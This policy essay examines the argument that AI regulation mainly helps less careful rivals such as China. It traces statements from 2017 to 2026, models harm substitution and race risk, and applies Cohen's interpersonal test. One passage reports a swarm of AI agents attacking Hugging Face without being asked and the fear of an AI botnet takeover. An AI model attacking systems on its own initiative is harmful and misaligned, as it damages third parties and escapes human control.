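# How to judge AI developers' argument that regulating them only helps their rivals

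## What AI developers have said about regulation and rivals

The rivals argument is the claim that a government should reject a rule on one AI developer or one country because the rule would mainly benefit less careful competitors. People who make it usually have China in mind. The common American version is that a federal or California rule binds only American companies, so Chinese companies would still develop the technology, with less care. Executives, investors, members of Congress and President Donald Trump have used the argument against measures ranging from a voluntary test to a halt to research.

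This section covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Some of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that JPMorgan analysts judged the open-weight models Moonshot AI and Z.ai released in the summer of 2026 to be close to the best American systems. A country's lead is the time it takes other countries to match its best models. Most people who make the rivals argument say they want to protect the American lead over China.

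Companies also oppose rules on other grounds. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out two in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and lawmakers who write rules early may miss the real dangers of a new technology. Some companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction that regulates them. Someone who makes the rivals argument can accept that AI is dangerous and that regulators are competent, and still reject a rule.

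### The three kinds of rule

Governments have passed or debated disclosure rules, testing rules and limits on development itself. The rivals argument has met all three.

Disclosure rules let a developer build and sell what it likes, but require it to publish its safety procedures and the tests it runs on its models, and to report serious safety incidents. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws of this type, all with Anthropic's support. Amodei said the company at first asked for nothing stronger because nobody in 2023 and 2024 could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so a binding safety standard might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. He argued that disclosure would at least produce the evidence for a better law later.

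Testing rules apply after a model is finished and before customers can use it. Amodei compares them to the Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that an aircraft be certified before an airline can fly it. Anthropic's proposal would cover models above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train and run an AI model. A qualified outside body would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn. In weaker versions, companies choose whether to submit a model.

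Limits on development restrict how fast or how far a company may develop its models, including models it never intends to sell. The bluntest limit is a moratorium. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. More recent proposals would limit the pace of development instead, for instance by restricting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

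### From Facebook to the AI Action Plan, 2017–2025

American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of what followed. The account is critical, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, but the statements quoted are on the public record. One of the earliest uses of the race argument was to raise money. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.) One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

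Mark Zuckerberg used the point to argue against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and took facial recognition as his example. If the United States restricted American innovation there, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who operate under different rules. He was talking about social media and privacy, years before ChatGPT, but later speakers made much the same argument.

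In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate to consider licensing and testing requirements for the most powerful models. In the same hearing, he warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Others put it more bluntly. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, said that month that the United States was in a precarious position and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation.

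In 2024, the argument became part of the campaign against California's SB 1047. According to Transformer, the bill was the first American proposal that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

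The day after Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, connected the two events, saying the old order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

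In March 2025, less than two years after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI sent the administration its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. It wrote that the right policies would ensure that American AI, built on democratic principles, "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and ties every proposal to it, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

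### Amodei and Trump, January to June 2026

Amodei had written about competition with China for some time, mostly in support of export controls, which are government limits on selling goods such as advanced chips to certain countries. In a 2024 essay he favoured an alliance of democracies that would build AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The United States has had broad chip export controls on China since October 2022. These controls slow the rival, so a person who believes firmly in the race can support them for that reason.

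Amodei was doubtful about limits at home. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". One reason he gave was that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and anyone with enough data and computing power can follow it. The other was the rivals argument. Even if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or because governments forced them to, he argued that authoritarian countries would keep going. Because the economic and military value of AI is too great and no one has a means of enforcement, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

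By June Amodei was asking for mandatory testing, but he considered the American lead in AI no less important than before. He compared a nation three years behind in powerful AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He gave export controls much of the credit for the lead and wanted Congress to tighten them.

Trump meanwhile used the argument against a voluntary measure. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that in May 2026 the White House had prepared an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It included a programme in which companies could volunteer their models for government testing 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way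 of that lead." Two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a slimmer version that was still voluntary but cut the 90 days to 30.

Trump's administration did not always treat the lead as a reason to leave models alone. That same month it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the government had to rely on export control law because the United States had no AI safety law to use.

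### The slowdown call of September 2026

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics immediately called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop on its own.

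On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He still thought he had been right to dismiss a pause in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, so developers would have had no good use for the extra months. He gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, drastically so since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

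His plan has three steps. First, frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, a step that Anthropic took on alone. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

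In January, Amodei had treated China's refusal to stop as a reason that slowing down was untenable, but by September he treated it as a difficulty for the plan to overcome. He wrote that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Qi reports that he also asked for tighter chip controls on China and for action against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He was still worried about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, attributes to the essay the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

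Among his competitors, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call, and Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' concerns a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that he described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

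Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued twice in three days that restricting AI would help China. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked him about regulating AI on 13 September, he answered that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that the country could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He said the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He rejected an international agency for AI, though he expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" when they met that month.

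In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced around the time of Xi's visit. Amodei also noted that a White House accord on superintelligence had since recommended outside evaluators across the industry.

### Who makes the argument now

Trump and Johnson are the most prominent people in government to make this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes the milder position that AI companies should answer for what they create and that the country must stay ahead of China. Sacks, who has left his White House post, raised other objections in September. He called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that hold back newer ones, and told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

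Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz is the argument's main proponent. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. In August 2025 the firm joined OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman in launching Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC raised more than $100 million, and Transformer quotes it as opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, backed the slowdown.

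Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race. The group's chief executive says that uncoordinated state laws will slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." This is an objection to having many different state laws, and a single federal law might satisfy it.

Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, applies similar reasoning to export controls. It calls them misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has argued more fully that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, China will have more reason to build its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also considers the risks of AI overblown, so he has less need than Amodei for an argument that weighs them against the race.

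Anthropic still makes the argument, but only against halting AI development entirely. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation on testing and on the pace of development, but called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In a separate paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic says America and its allies mostly need to avoid squandering their advantage, and above all to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

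## Writing the argument out and finding what it must show

Most of the statements in the public debate are a sentence or two long. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, a newspaper guide to the debate, gives the main argument against regulation as "It will let China get ahead." That is a prediction. It becomes a reason to reject a rule only when the speaker adds a view about what the rule is for and some further claims about the rivals. Written out, the rivals argument looks like this:

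1. A rule on AI should not leave people worse protected than they would be without it.
2. This rule would slow the developer that has to follow it.
3. Rivals would take that developer's place or overtake it.
4. Those rivals are more dangerous.

Therefore lawmakers should reject the rule.

The first claim, about worse protection, is the normative premise, which concerns what ought to happen. Few people would deny it, because a safety rule that leaves people less safe has failed. The other three are factual premises about what will happen, and the developers' own choices affect whether some of them come true.

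All four premises can be true of a rule worth having. Suppose a testing rule delays a model by a day, and in that time a handful of customers switch to a slightly less careful company. If the testing also catches a serious fault, people are better protected overall. To reach its conclusion, the argument must also show that rivals would add more harm than the rule would prevent, and people who make the argument rarely state this step.

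*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a version of the argument so strong that it doesn't need this step. On this view, which Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, any extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety gain from oversight. Abiri, a law professor who rejects the view, splits it into three assumptions: that a burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation holds innovation back a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes the country safer on balance. The first is a useful addition to the four premises, because if rivals would catch up within months whatever the law required, a rule that delays developers by a few weeks matters less than it seems to.

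"More dangerous" is also ambiguous. A rival may be careless, so that its models more often escape its control or help someone build a weapon. Or it may be careful but answer to a government that would use powerful AI to dominate other people. Anthropic is worried about domination when it argues that democracies must lead in AI, since it connects leadership with the power to shape AI's rules and norms. If Chinese developers became as careful as American ones, the worry about carelessness would be resolved, but the worry about domination would largely remain.

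### Leaving, losing to competitors at home, and losing to China

Developers and politicians use "rivals" to mean different groups, and the argument's factual premises are easier to defend for some of these groups than for others.

Sometimes a company says it will leave a jurisdiction or withhold its products there. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too burdensome, and Abiri cites this as a use of the competition argument. The weak point in such cases is the claim that the company's replacements would be more dangerous. Any company that replaces it in Europe must also follow the European rule, so customers may end up safer than they were with the original company before the rule. Open-weight models are an exception, because people can run them without the regulator knowing. The larger loss is usually that people can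 no longer use a good product, which is a fair objection to a rule but doesn't show that the replacements are more dangerous.

A company may instead say that its competitors at home will take its place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts the basic point that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model of three competing companies to estimate the effect. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the model, when all three race, each spends half its compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts this research almost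 to nothing, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three cut back as far as that one company did, it falls to 6%. One company acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the benefit of the common rule.

Gan chose the inputs for illustration (the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group), so the percentages are not forecasts and only their direction matters. Competition at home is a good reason to doubt voluntary pledges and rules that bind one company but exempt its serious competitors, but a poor reason to reject a law that binds them all, since no home competitor can then get ahead by ignoring the law.

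In Gan's example, the two other companies also slowed down a little instead of taking over the lost work. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when rivals would hold back like this without any law. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and that would both lose everything in a disaster. Both race if the risk is low, but racing is no longer stable once the risk is high enough. There is then an equilibrium in which a firm that gets ahead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models from each other for a while, as AI developers can.

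The argument is hardest to answer when the rivals are Chinese, because Congress cannot make a Chinese company follow an American rule. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports David Sacks's warning that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months.

Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, finds two claims in this version, that the United States will fall behind and that the rule will achieve nothing because the same harms will arise anyway. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks the second claim is wrong for any harm that a domestic rule can prevent by itself. Congress had no reason to wait for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because American power plants were polluting American air. Likewise, American law can deal with an AI system that defrauds Americans, whatever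 China does. Sunstein grants that a badly designed rule could do damage, for example by holding back AI that defends against cyberattacks along with AI that carries them out.

Matt Reardon, a reader, replied under the article that the present debate is about a different class of rules, ones strong enough to protect against existential risk, and that these directly affect the capabilities where the winner may take everything. His reply is reasonable, but he concedes a lot by not challenging the ordinary rules against fraud, theft and unsafe products.

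Speakers also tend to confuse losing some of a lead with losing all of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to absorb. In the basic version of the model, a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone is never overtaken, although its lead shrinks. The claim that China "will overtake us" is therefore much stronger than the claim that a rule would narrow the gap.

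### Counting the harm that moves to rivals

When the worry is that customers will move to less careful companies, simple arithmetic shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose a developer carries out an amount of activity A, such as the number of tasks its models perform in a year, and each unit causes an average harm h. A rule lowers the harm per unit to h′ and reduces the developer's activity by x. Rivals take over a fraction s of the lost activity, called the substitution share, and each unit they take over causes w times the original harm h.

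Without the rule, total harm is Ah. With it, the developer causes (A − x)h′ and the rivals add s·x·w·h. So the rule reduces harm if

Ah − (A − x)h′ > s·x·w·h

The left side is the harm that the rule stops the regulated developer from causing, and the right side is the harm that rivals add. Neither side includes the business rivals already had, because they would do it with or without the rule.

In an invented example, a developer starts with 100 units of activity, each causing 1 unit of harm. A rule makes each unit 20% safer (h′ = 0.8), but the developer loses 2 units of activity. Rivals take over both (s = 1), and each unit of their activity causes three times as much harm as the developer's did before the rule (w = 3). The developer now causes 98 × 0.8 = 78.4 units of harm and the rivals add 2 × 3 = 6, so total harm falls from 100 to 84.4. The rule would backfire only if the rivals' activity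 were more than 10.8 times as harmful, because the rule cuts the developer's harm by 21.6 units and moves only 2 units of activity to rivals.

Changing one number at a time shows where the argument becomes strong. In every row the rivals are three times as dangerous, and harm without the rule is 100.

| Case | Harm with the rule | Rule backfires if rivals are more dangerous by a factor above |
|---|---|---|
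| Invented case above | 84.4 | 10.8 |
| Rivals take over only half the lost activity | 81.4 | 21.6 |
| Developer loses 10 units of activity instead of 2 | 102 | 2.8 |
| Rule costs 2 units and makes nothing safer | 104 | 1 |

The rivals argument is strongest against a rule that drives away a lot of activity or makes the remaining activity no safer. If the remaining activity is no safer (h′ = h), the rule increases total harm whenever s times w is above 1. If rivals pick up all the lost business, that happens even when they are only slightly more dangerous. A requirement that only produces paperwork could have this effect. The same test applies to a developer that withdraws completely. If its replacements are three times as dangerous, harm rises once they take over more than a third of its business.

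The formula leaves out the benefits of AI, which anyone judging a whole rule would have to add. It also treats w as fixed, though a rival's behaviour may depend on how the race is going. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants responded to what their opponent had just done. If companies behave like the participants in this game, a rule that lets a rival catch up could make the rival more careful and the developer that falls behind less careful.

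A rule can affect the substitution share too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the security requirements in safety laws make it harder for Chinese spies to steal American models, so it is uncertain whether these laws help or hurt America in the race.

In the invented case, the rule removes 21.6 units of harm, and the rivals who gain business add back 6 of them, or about 28%. The rule partly helps rivals, but it does not only help them, because most of the protection remains. Almost any rule that costs a company money partly helps some competitor, including rules on drug trials and aircraft inspections. Someone who shows that rivals would gain still has to compare that drawback with the rule's benefit.

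### When the question is who leads

The fear behind Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is that the first country to build very powerful AI may gain an advantage that others cannot undo. For people who share this fear, the quantities to compare are probabilities, because adding up harm unit by unit does not capture what they fear.

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of being overtaken by a rival by one point. The rule is worth having if a catastrophe would be worse than being overtaken. If the rule raises the chance of being overtaken by five points, it is worth having only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would accept the rule even then, because a country that has lost a race still has its people and some chance of recovering.

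The chance of catastrophe has to include disasters that the rival causes. Suppose a rival in the lead would add 20 percentage points to that chance. Each extra point on the chance of being overtaken then adds 0.2 points to the chance of catastrophe. A rule that directly cuts the chance of catastrophe by one point, but raises the chance of being overtaken by five, therefore leaves the overall chance of catastrophe unchanged and the lead less secure. This form of the rivals argument is sound, but its conclusion depends entirely on the numbers.

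In Gan's model of two countries, regulating the leader can either lower or raise the chance of catastrophe, which is 80% if both race at full speed. A rule that fixes the leader's capability research at 5% of its compute and its safety research at 25% lowers the chance to 41%, even though the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk, which slows development whenever the danger gets too high, raises it to 97%. Requiring the leader to do its research with older models raises it to 87%. The last two rules would make the leader safer if it had no rival. But they slow the leader late in the process, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower then draws close with dangerous models of its own.

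Those results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other. Gan also tries assuming that the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too. The chance of catastrophe is then 99% under racing, 99% under the risk ceiling and 97% under the older-models rule, so neither rule is worse than racing. The case against these two rules therefore holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger for everybody. Trump seems to believe something like this. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said in September that winning would help to address the risks.

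The rivals argument is stronger if AI is a winner-takes-all race. When second place is worth almost nothing and a country cannot recover later, even a small delay matters a great deal, because it slightly raises the chance of being overtaken. In most technologies, though, second place is worth a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that every developed country now has electricity and cars, regardless of who won the race for them. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes, only somewhat less stealthy ones. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not. AI would be like nuclear weapons if it began improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Otherwise, a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI.

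Companies also have reason to doubt the prize for being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, note that a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI. The race may also have no end, so that companies have to keep defending any lead. Gan's model of three companies shows how much the advantage of arriving early matters. In the main case, a company a year ahead of two level competitors has a 55% chance of the prize, against a third if all three are level. If the prize is half as sensitive to arriving early, the companies cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 8%. If it is twice as sensitive, they raise it to 95%, the most the model allows.

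But if AI could improve itself that fast, its developers would have very little time to find and fix a dangerous fault, so the speed that makes second place so bad would also make a catastrophe more likely. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes this point against people who say both that AI is too ordinary to need safety rules and that it is too decisive to allow any delay. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, adds in TIME that the AI itself may win the race. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because someone else might sprint less carefully.

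Officials may still choose to sprint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable. That is consistent only if they think being overtaken is about as bad as losing control, or far more likely. Even an official who thinks the two are equally bad should accept a rule that cuts the chance of losing control by two percentage points and raises the chance of being overtaken by one.

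## Cohen's test for arguments that the speaker helps to make true

AI developers help decide whether some factual premises of the rivals argument come true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen worked out how to judge such arguments in a dispute about British income tax. In his Stanford lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) asked whether an argument for a policy still justifies it when the people mentioned in the argument present it themselves.

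### The argument for a lower top tax rate

In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, the finance minister in Margaret Thatcher's government, cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 percent to 40 percent. The Labour Party planned, in effect, to put it back up. Some supporters of the cut argued that rich people deserve what they earn or have a right to it, and others that economic growth increases total human happiness. Cohen, a socialist, rejected these arguments, but he found it harder to dismiss the argument that high pay leads talented people to produce more, and that poor people end up better off as a result.

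The liberal-left philosopher John Rawls defended the moral idea behind this argument in his influential book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that people owe their talents mainly to genetic and other luck, so talent alone gives nobody a right to be richer. But he thought it a mistake to insist on equality if poor people lost by it. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities that benefit the worst off. Suppose a country could pay everyone £20,000 a year, or pay most people £25,000 and a talented few £60,000. Rawls would allow the unequal arrangement if no other arrangement could give the worst off more than £25,000. Cohen also accepted the difference principle, but in a slightly looser form that permits inequalities that neither help nor hurt the worst off.

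Applied to the tax, the argument looks like this:

1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst off better off.
2. Talented rich people produce more when the top rate is 40 percent than when it is 60 percent, and the worst off gain from this.

Therefore the government should not raise the top rate to 60 percent.

Cohen objected to high pay for talented people who could do the same work for less, but not to extra pay for especially unpleasant jobs. Left-wing liberals usually attack the factual premise by denying that the large inequalities in Britain and America help the poor. Cohen did not question the claims that high earners work harder when they keep more of their pay and that poor people benefit.

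He also considered only what he called the naked version of the argument, in which the speaker does not claim that high earners deserve their money or have a right to it. Cohen thought this version left high earners without a good answer when someone asked why they would work less if the tax went up, though people who use it often think it is stronger because it avoids controversial moral claims.

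### When the kidnapper makes the argument

Whether an argument persuades can depend on who makes it. I can excuse a driver for turning right on a red light because he does not know that the rules are different outside California, but the driver cannot give that excuse himself at that moment. Cohen also describes an American advertisement from 1943 that invited readers to write to a prisoner of war and explain why they had not bought war bonds that month. Its sample letters, about a threadbare coat and a missed holiday, break off because the prisoner would not understand.

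Cohen was most interested in speakers whose own choices make a premise of their argument true. His example is a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay.

Therefore the parents should pay.

A police officer or a family friend could honestly give this advice. Paying may encourage more kidnapping and means giving in to a vile threat, but Cohen thought parents are often right to pay because so much is at stake.

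If the kidnapper makes the argument himself, he has to say, "I shall not return your child unless you pay me." The premises are as true as before, and the conclusion still follows. But the parents can now ask him why he is keeping the child. The police officer could answer that question by saying that the kidnapper's intentions are not her doing, but the kidnapper has no good answer.

Cohen argues that the kidnapper's main offence is keeping the child, and that telling the parents how to get the child back may even help them. But he thinks the kidnapper should still be ashamed to make the argument, because the kidnapper himself makes its second premise true.

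The kidnapper's position is also incoherent. If he really believed that children should be with their parents, he would let the child go. Cohen found the same incoherence in rich people who say that public policy should put the poor first and then work less when taxes rise. The kidnapper could make his position consistent by holding instead that parents should pay to recover kidnapped children, but he still could not justify keeping the child. Making an argument consistent therefore isn't enough to pass Cohen's test.

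### The interpersonal test and the people it applies to

Most arguments for a policy include a prediction about what people will do if the government adopts it. Cohen calls a justification comprehensive when the predicted behaviour is itself justified. Many sensible policies lack a comprehensive justification. For example, governments punish burglars to reduce burglary, and the burglars' behaviour isn't justified. Cohen thinks this doesn't count against the policy, but he sees it as a sign that something is wrong with the society.

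Cohen uses the interpersonal test to check whether a justification is comprehensive. He asks whether the argument would still justify the policy no matter which member of society made it to which other member. He is concerned with arguments that fail because the speaker cannot answer a demand for justification that other speakers would not face.

Cohen tests the tax argument by imagining a group of well-paid managers and professionals making it to low-paid workers, unemployed people and people who depend on welfare. The managers tell them that public policy should help the worst off, that managers will work less if the tax goes up, and that the poor will suffer for it. A poor person can point out that the managers would still be much richer than she is if they worked just as hard at the 60 percent tax rate, and ask why they intend to work less. The managers cannot reply that the inequality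 is necessary to help her, because their own choice to work less is what makes it necessary.

Cohen connects the test with what he calls a justificatory community, in which people expect one another to justify behaviour that forms part of the case for a policy. Harold Wilson's government defended some economic policies by saying that bankers in Zurich would otherwise react badly. British ministers did not ask the bankers to explain themselves, because the bankers were foreigners whose reactions Britain simply had to deal with. Cohen thinks a British government could properly ask its own citizens to explain themselves. Citizens who reply that they owe nobody an explanation are, in his phrase, asking to be treated as "a set of Martians", whose behaviour the rest of us predict and prepare for without expecting to discuss it.

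Cohen also discussed fellow academics in Britain who argued that universities should pay them more because they would otherwise leave for better salaries abroad. Many who were tempted to leave said "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad." Cohen thought they used the third person to avoid the question of whether they should leave. The prediction may have been accurate, and higher pay may have been the right policy, but academics who were thinking of leaving, unlike an economist studying migration, were predicting their own choices.

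A speaker who makes a premise true may be justified in doing so. Cohen wrote during the Soviet Union's last year, when Lithuania was trying to leave it. He imagined Moscow's generals telling the Lithuanian leaders that persisting would cause bloodshed, because the army would intervene. The Lithuanians could reply that intervening would cause bloodshed, because they would persist. Each side relies on its own intentions, so neither can settle the matter by predicting what it will do. Each has to justify its intention, and one of them may be able to.

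Cohen leaves open who should belong to such a community. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, a blog post on a later version of the lectures, Bertram (2009) is unsure whether an academic does wrong to demand higher pay at home if the foreign university is in a country that also follows the difference principle. Sean Aas raises a more general problem in a comment on the post. The test may show that high earners and poor people are not in community with each other, but Cohen needs a further argument to show that this is unjust. In the lectures, Cohen stated but did not defend his view that a society is less democratic when it makes policy around behaviour that some citizens cannot justify to the others.

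### Unable or unwilling

The kidnapper could release the child at any time. If high earners could not work as hard at a 60 percent tax rate, they would not be making the premise true in the same way, and nobody could reasonably blame them for it. So Cohen had to show that they could work as hard at that rate.

Cohen accepted that some executives might need expensive holidays and comfortable homes to recover from their work, but people on very high salaries could still afford these after paying 60 percent tax. A better defence is that executives need the prospect of a large reward to motivate them. Cohen compared this to giving a biscuit to a performing dog, which doesn't need the calories but won't do the trick again without one. He thought this defence had a little truth in it but made talented people sound feebler than they are. A tax rise makes it less attractive to stay late at the office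 or chase one more order, but people can still do these things.

He also asked why low rewards discourage people. Some are used to high pay, but habits change, at least between one generation and the next. Others believe they have a right to high pay. If that belief stops them working, an argument that relies on their discouragement is circular, because it uses their belief in a right to high pay to show that high pay is right. It also brings back the claim about rights that the naked version of the argument leaves out.

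Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher who commented on the lectures in a seminar, thought Cohen had moved too fast, because people cannot summon some motives at will. A runner may need competition to achieve her fastest times, however hard she tries alone. If money motivates some people the way competition motivates her, they may be unable to produce the same work without it. Scheffler asked for a serious psychology of egalitarianism, an account of what would motivate people in a society that did not pay large incentives. Cohen accepted the criticism and said that part of his case remained unproven. But he pointed out that Scheffler's runner wants to do well and outshine others, which people can do without extra money. He added that nobody would need to be heroic, because other talented people in an egalitarian society would also accept modest salaries.

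Matt Steinglass, another of Bertram's readers, thinks it ridiculous to accuse high earners of blackmail, the word Bertram uses for their argument. He gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who tells his wife that he will drink any wine she brings home, and asks her not to buy it. The alcoholic is predicting his own behaviour, not blackmailing her. But the example supports Cohen's distinction, because the alcoholic is describing a weakness he is trying to overcome and asking for help with it. Bertram answers that Cohen would not call extra pay unjust for people who literally could not make the extra effort without it. How many high earners are in that position is a question for psychologists and economists, but Cohen relied mostly on his own sense of what such people can do, which is the weakest part of his case.

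### Three positions a high earner can be in

Cohen divides people who could work just as hard at a 60 percent tax rate as at 40 percent into three cases, according to how they rank three outcomes: the same work at 40 percent, the same work at 60 percent, and less work at 60 percent. They all like the first best. The poor do best with the same work at 60 percent, because the government collects more money, then with the same work at 40 percent, and worst with less work at 60 percent. Cohen's table, slightly rearranged, is below.

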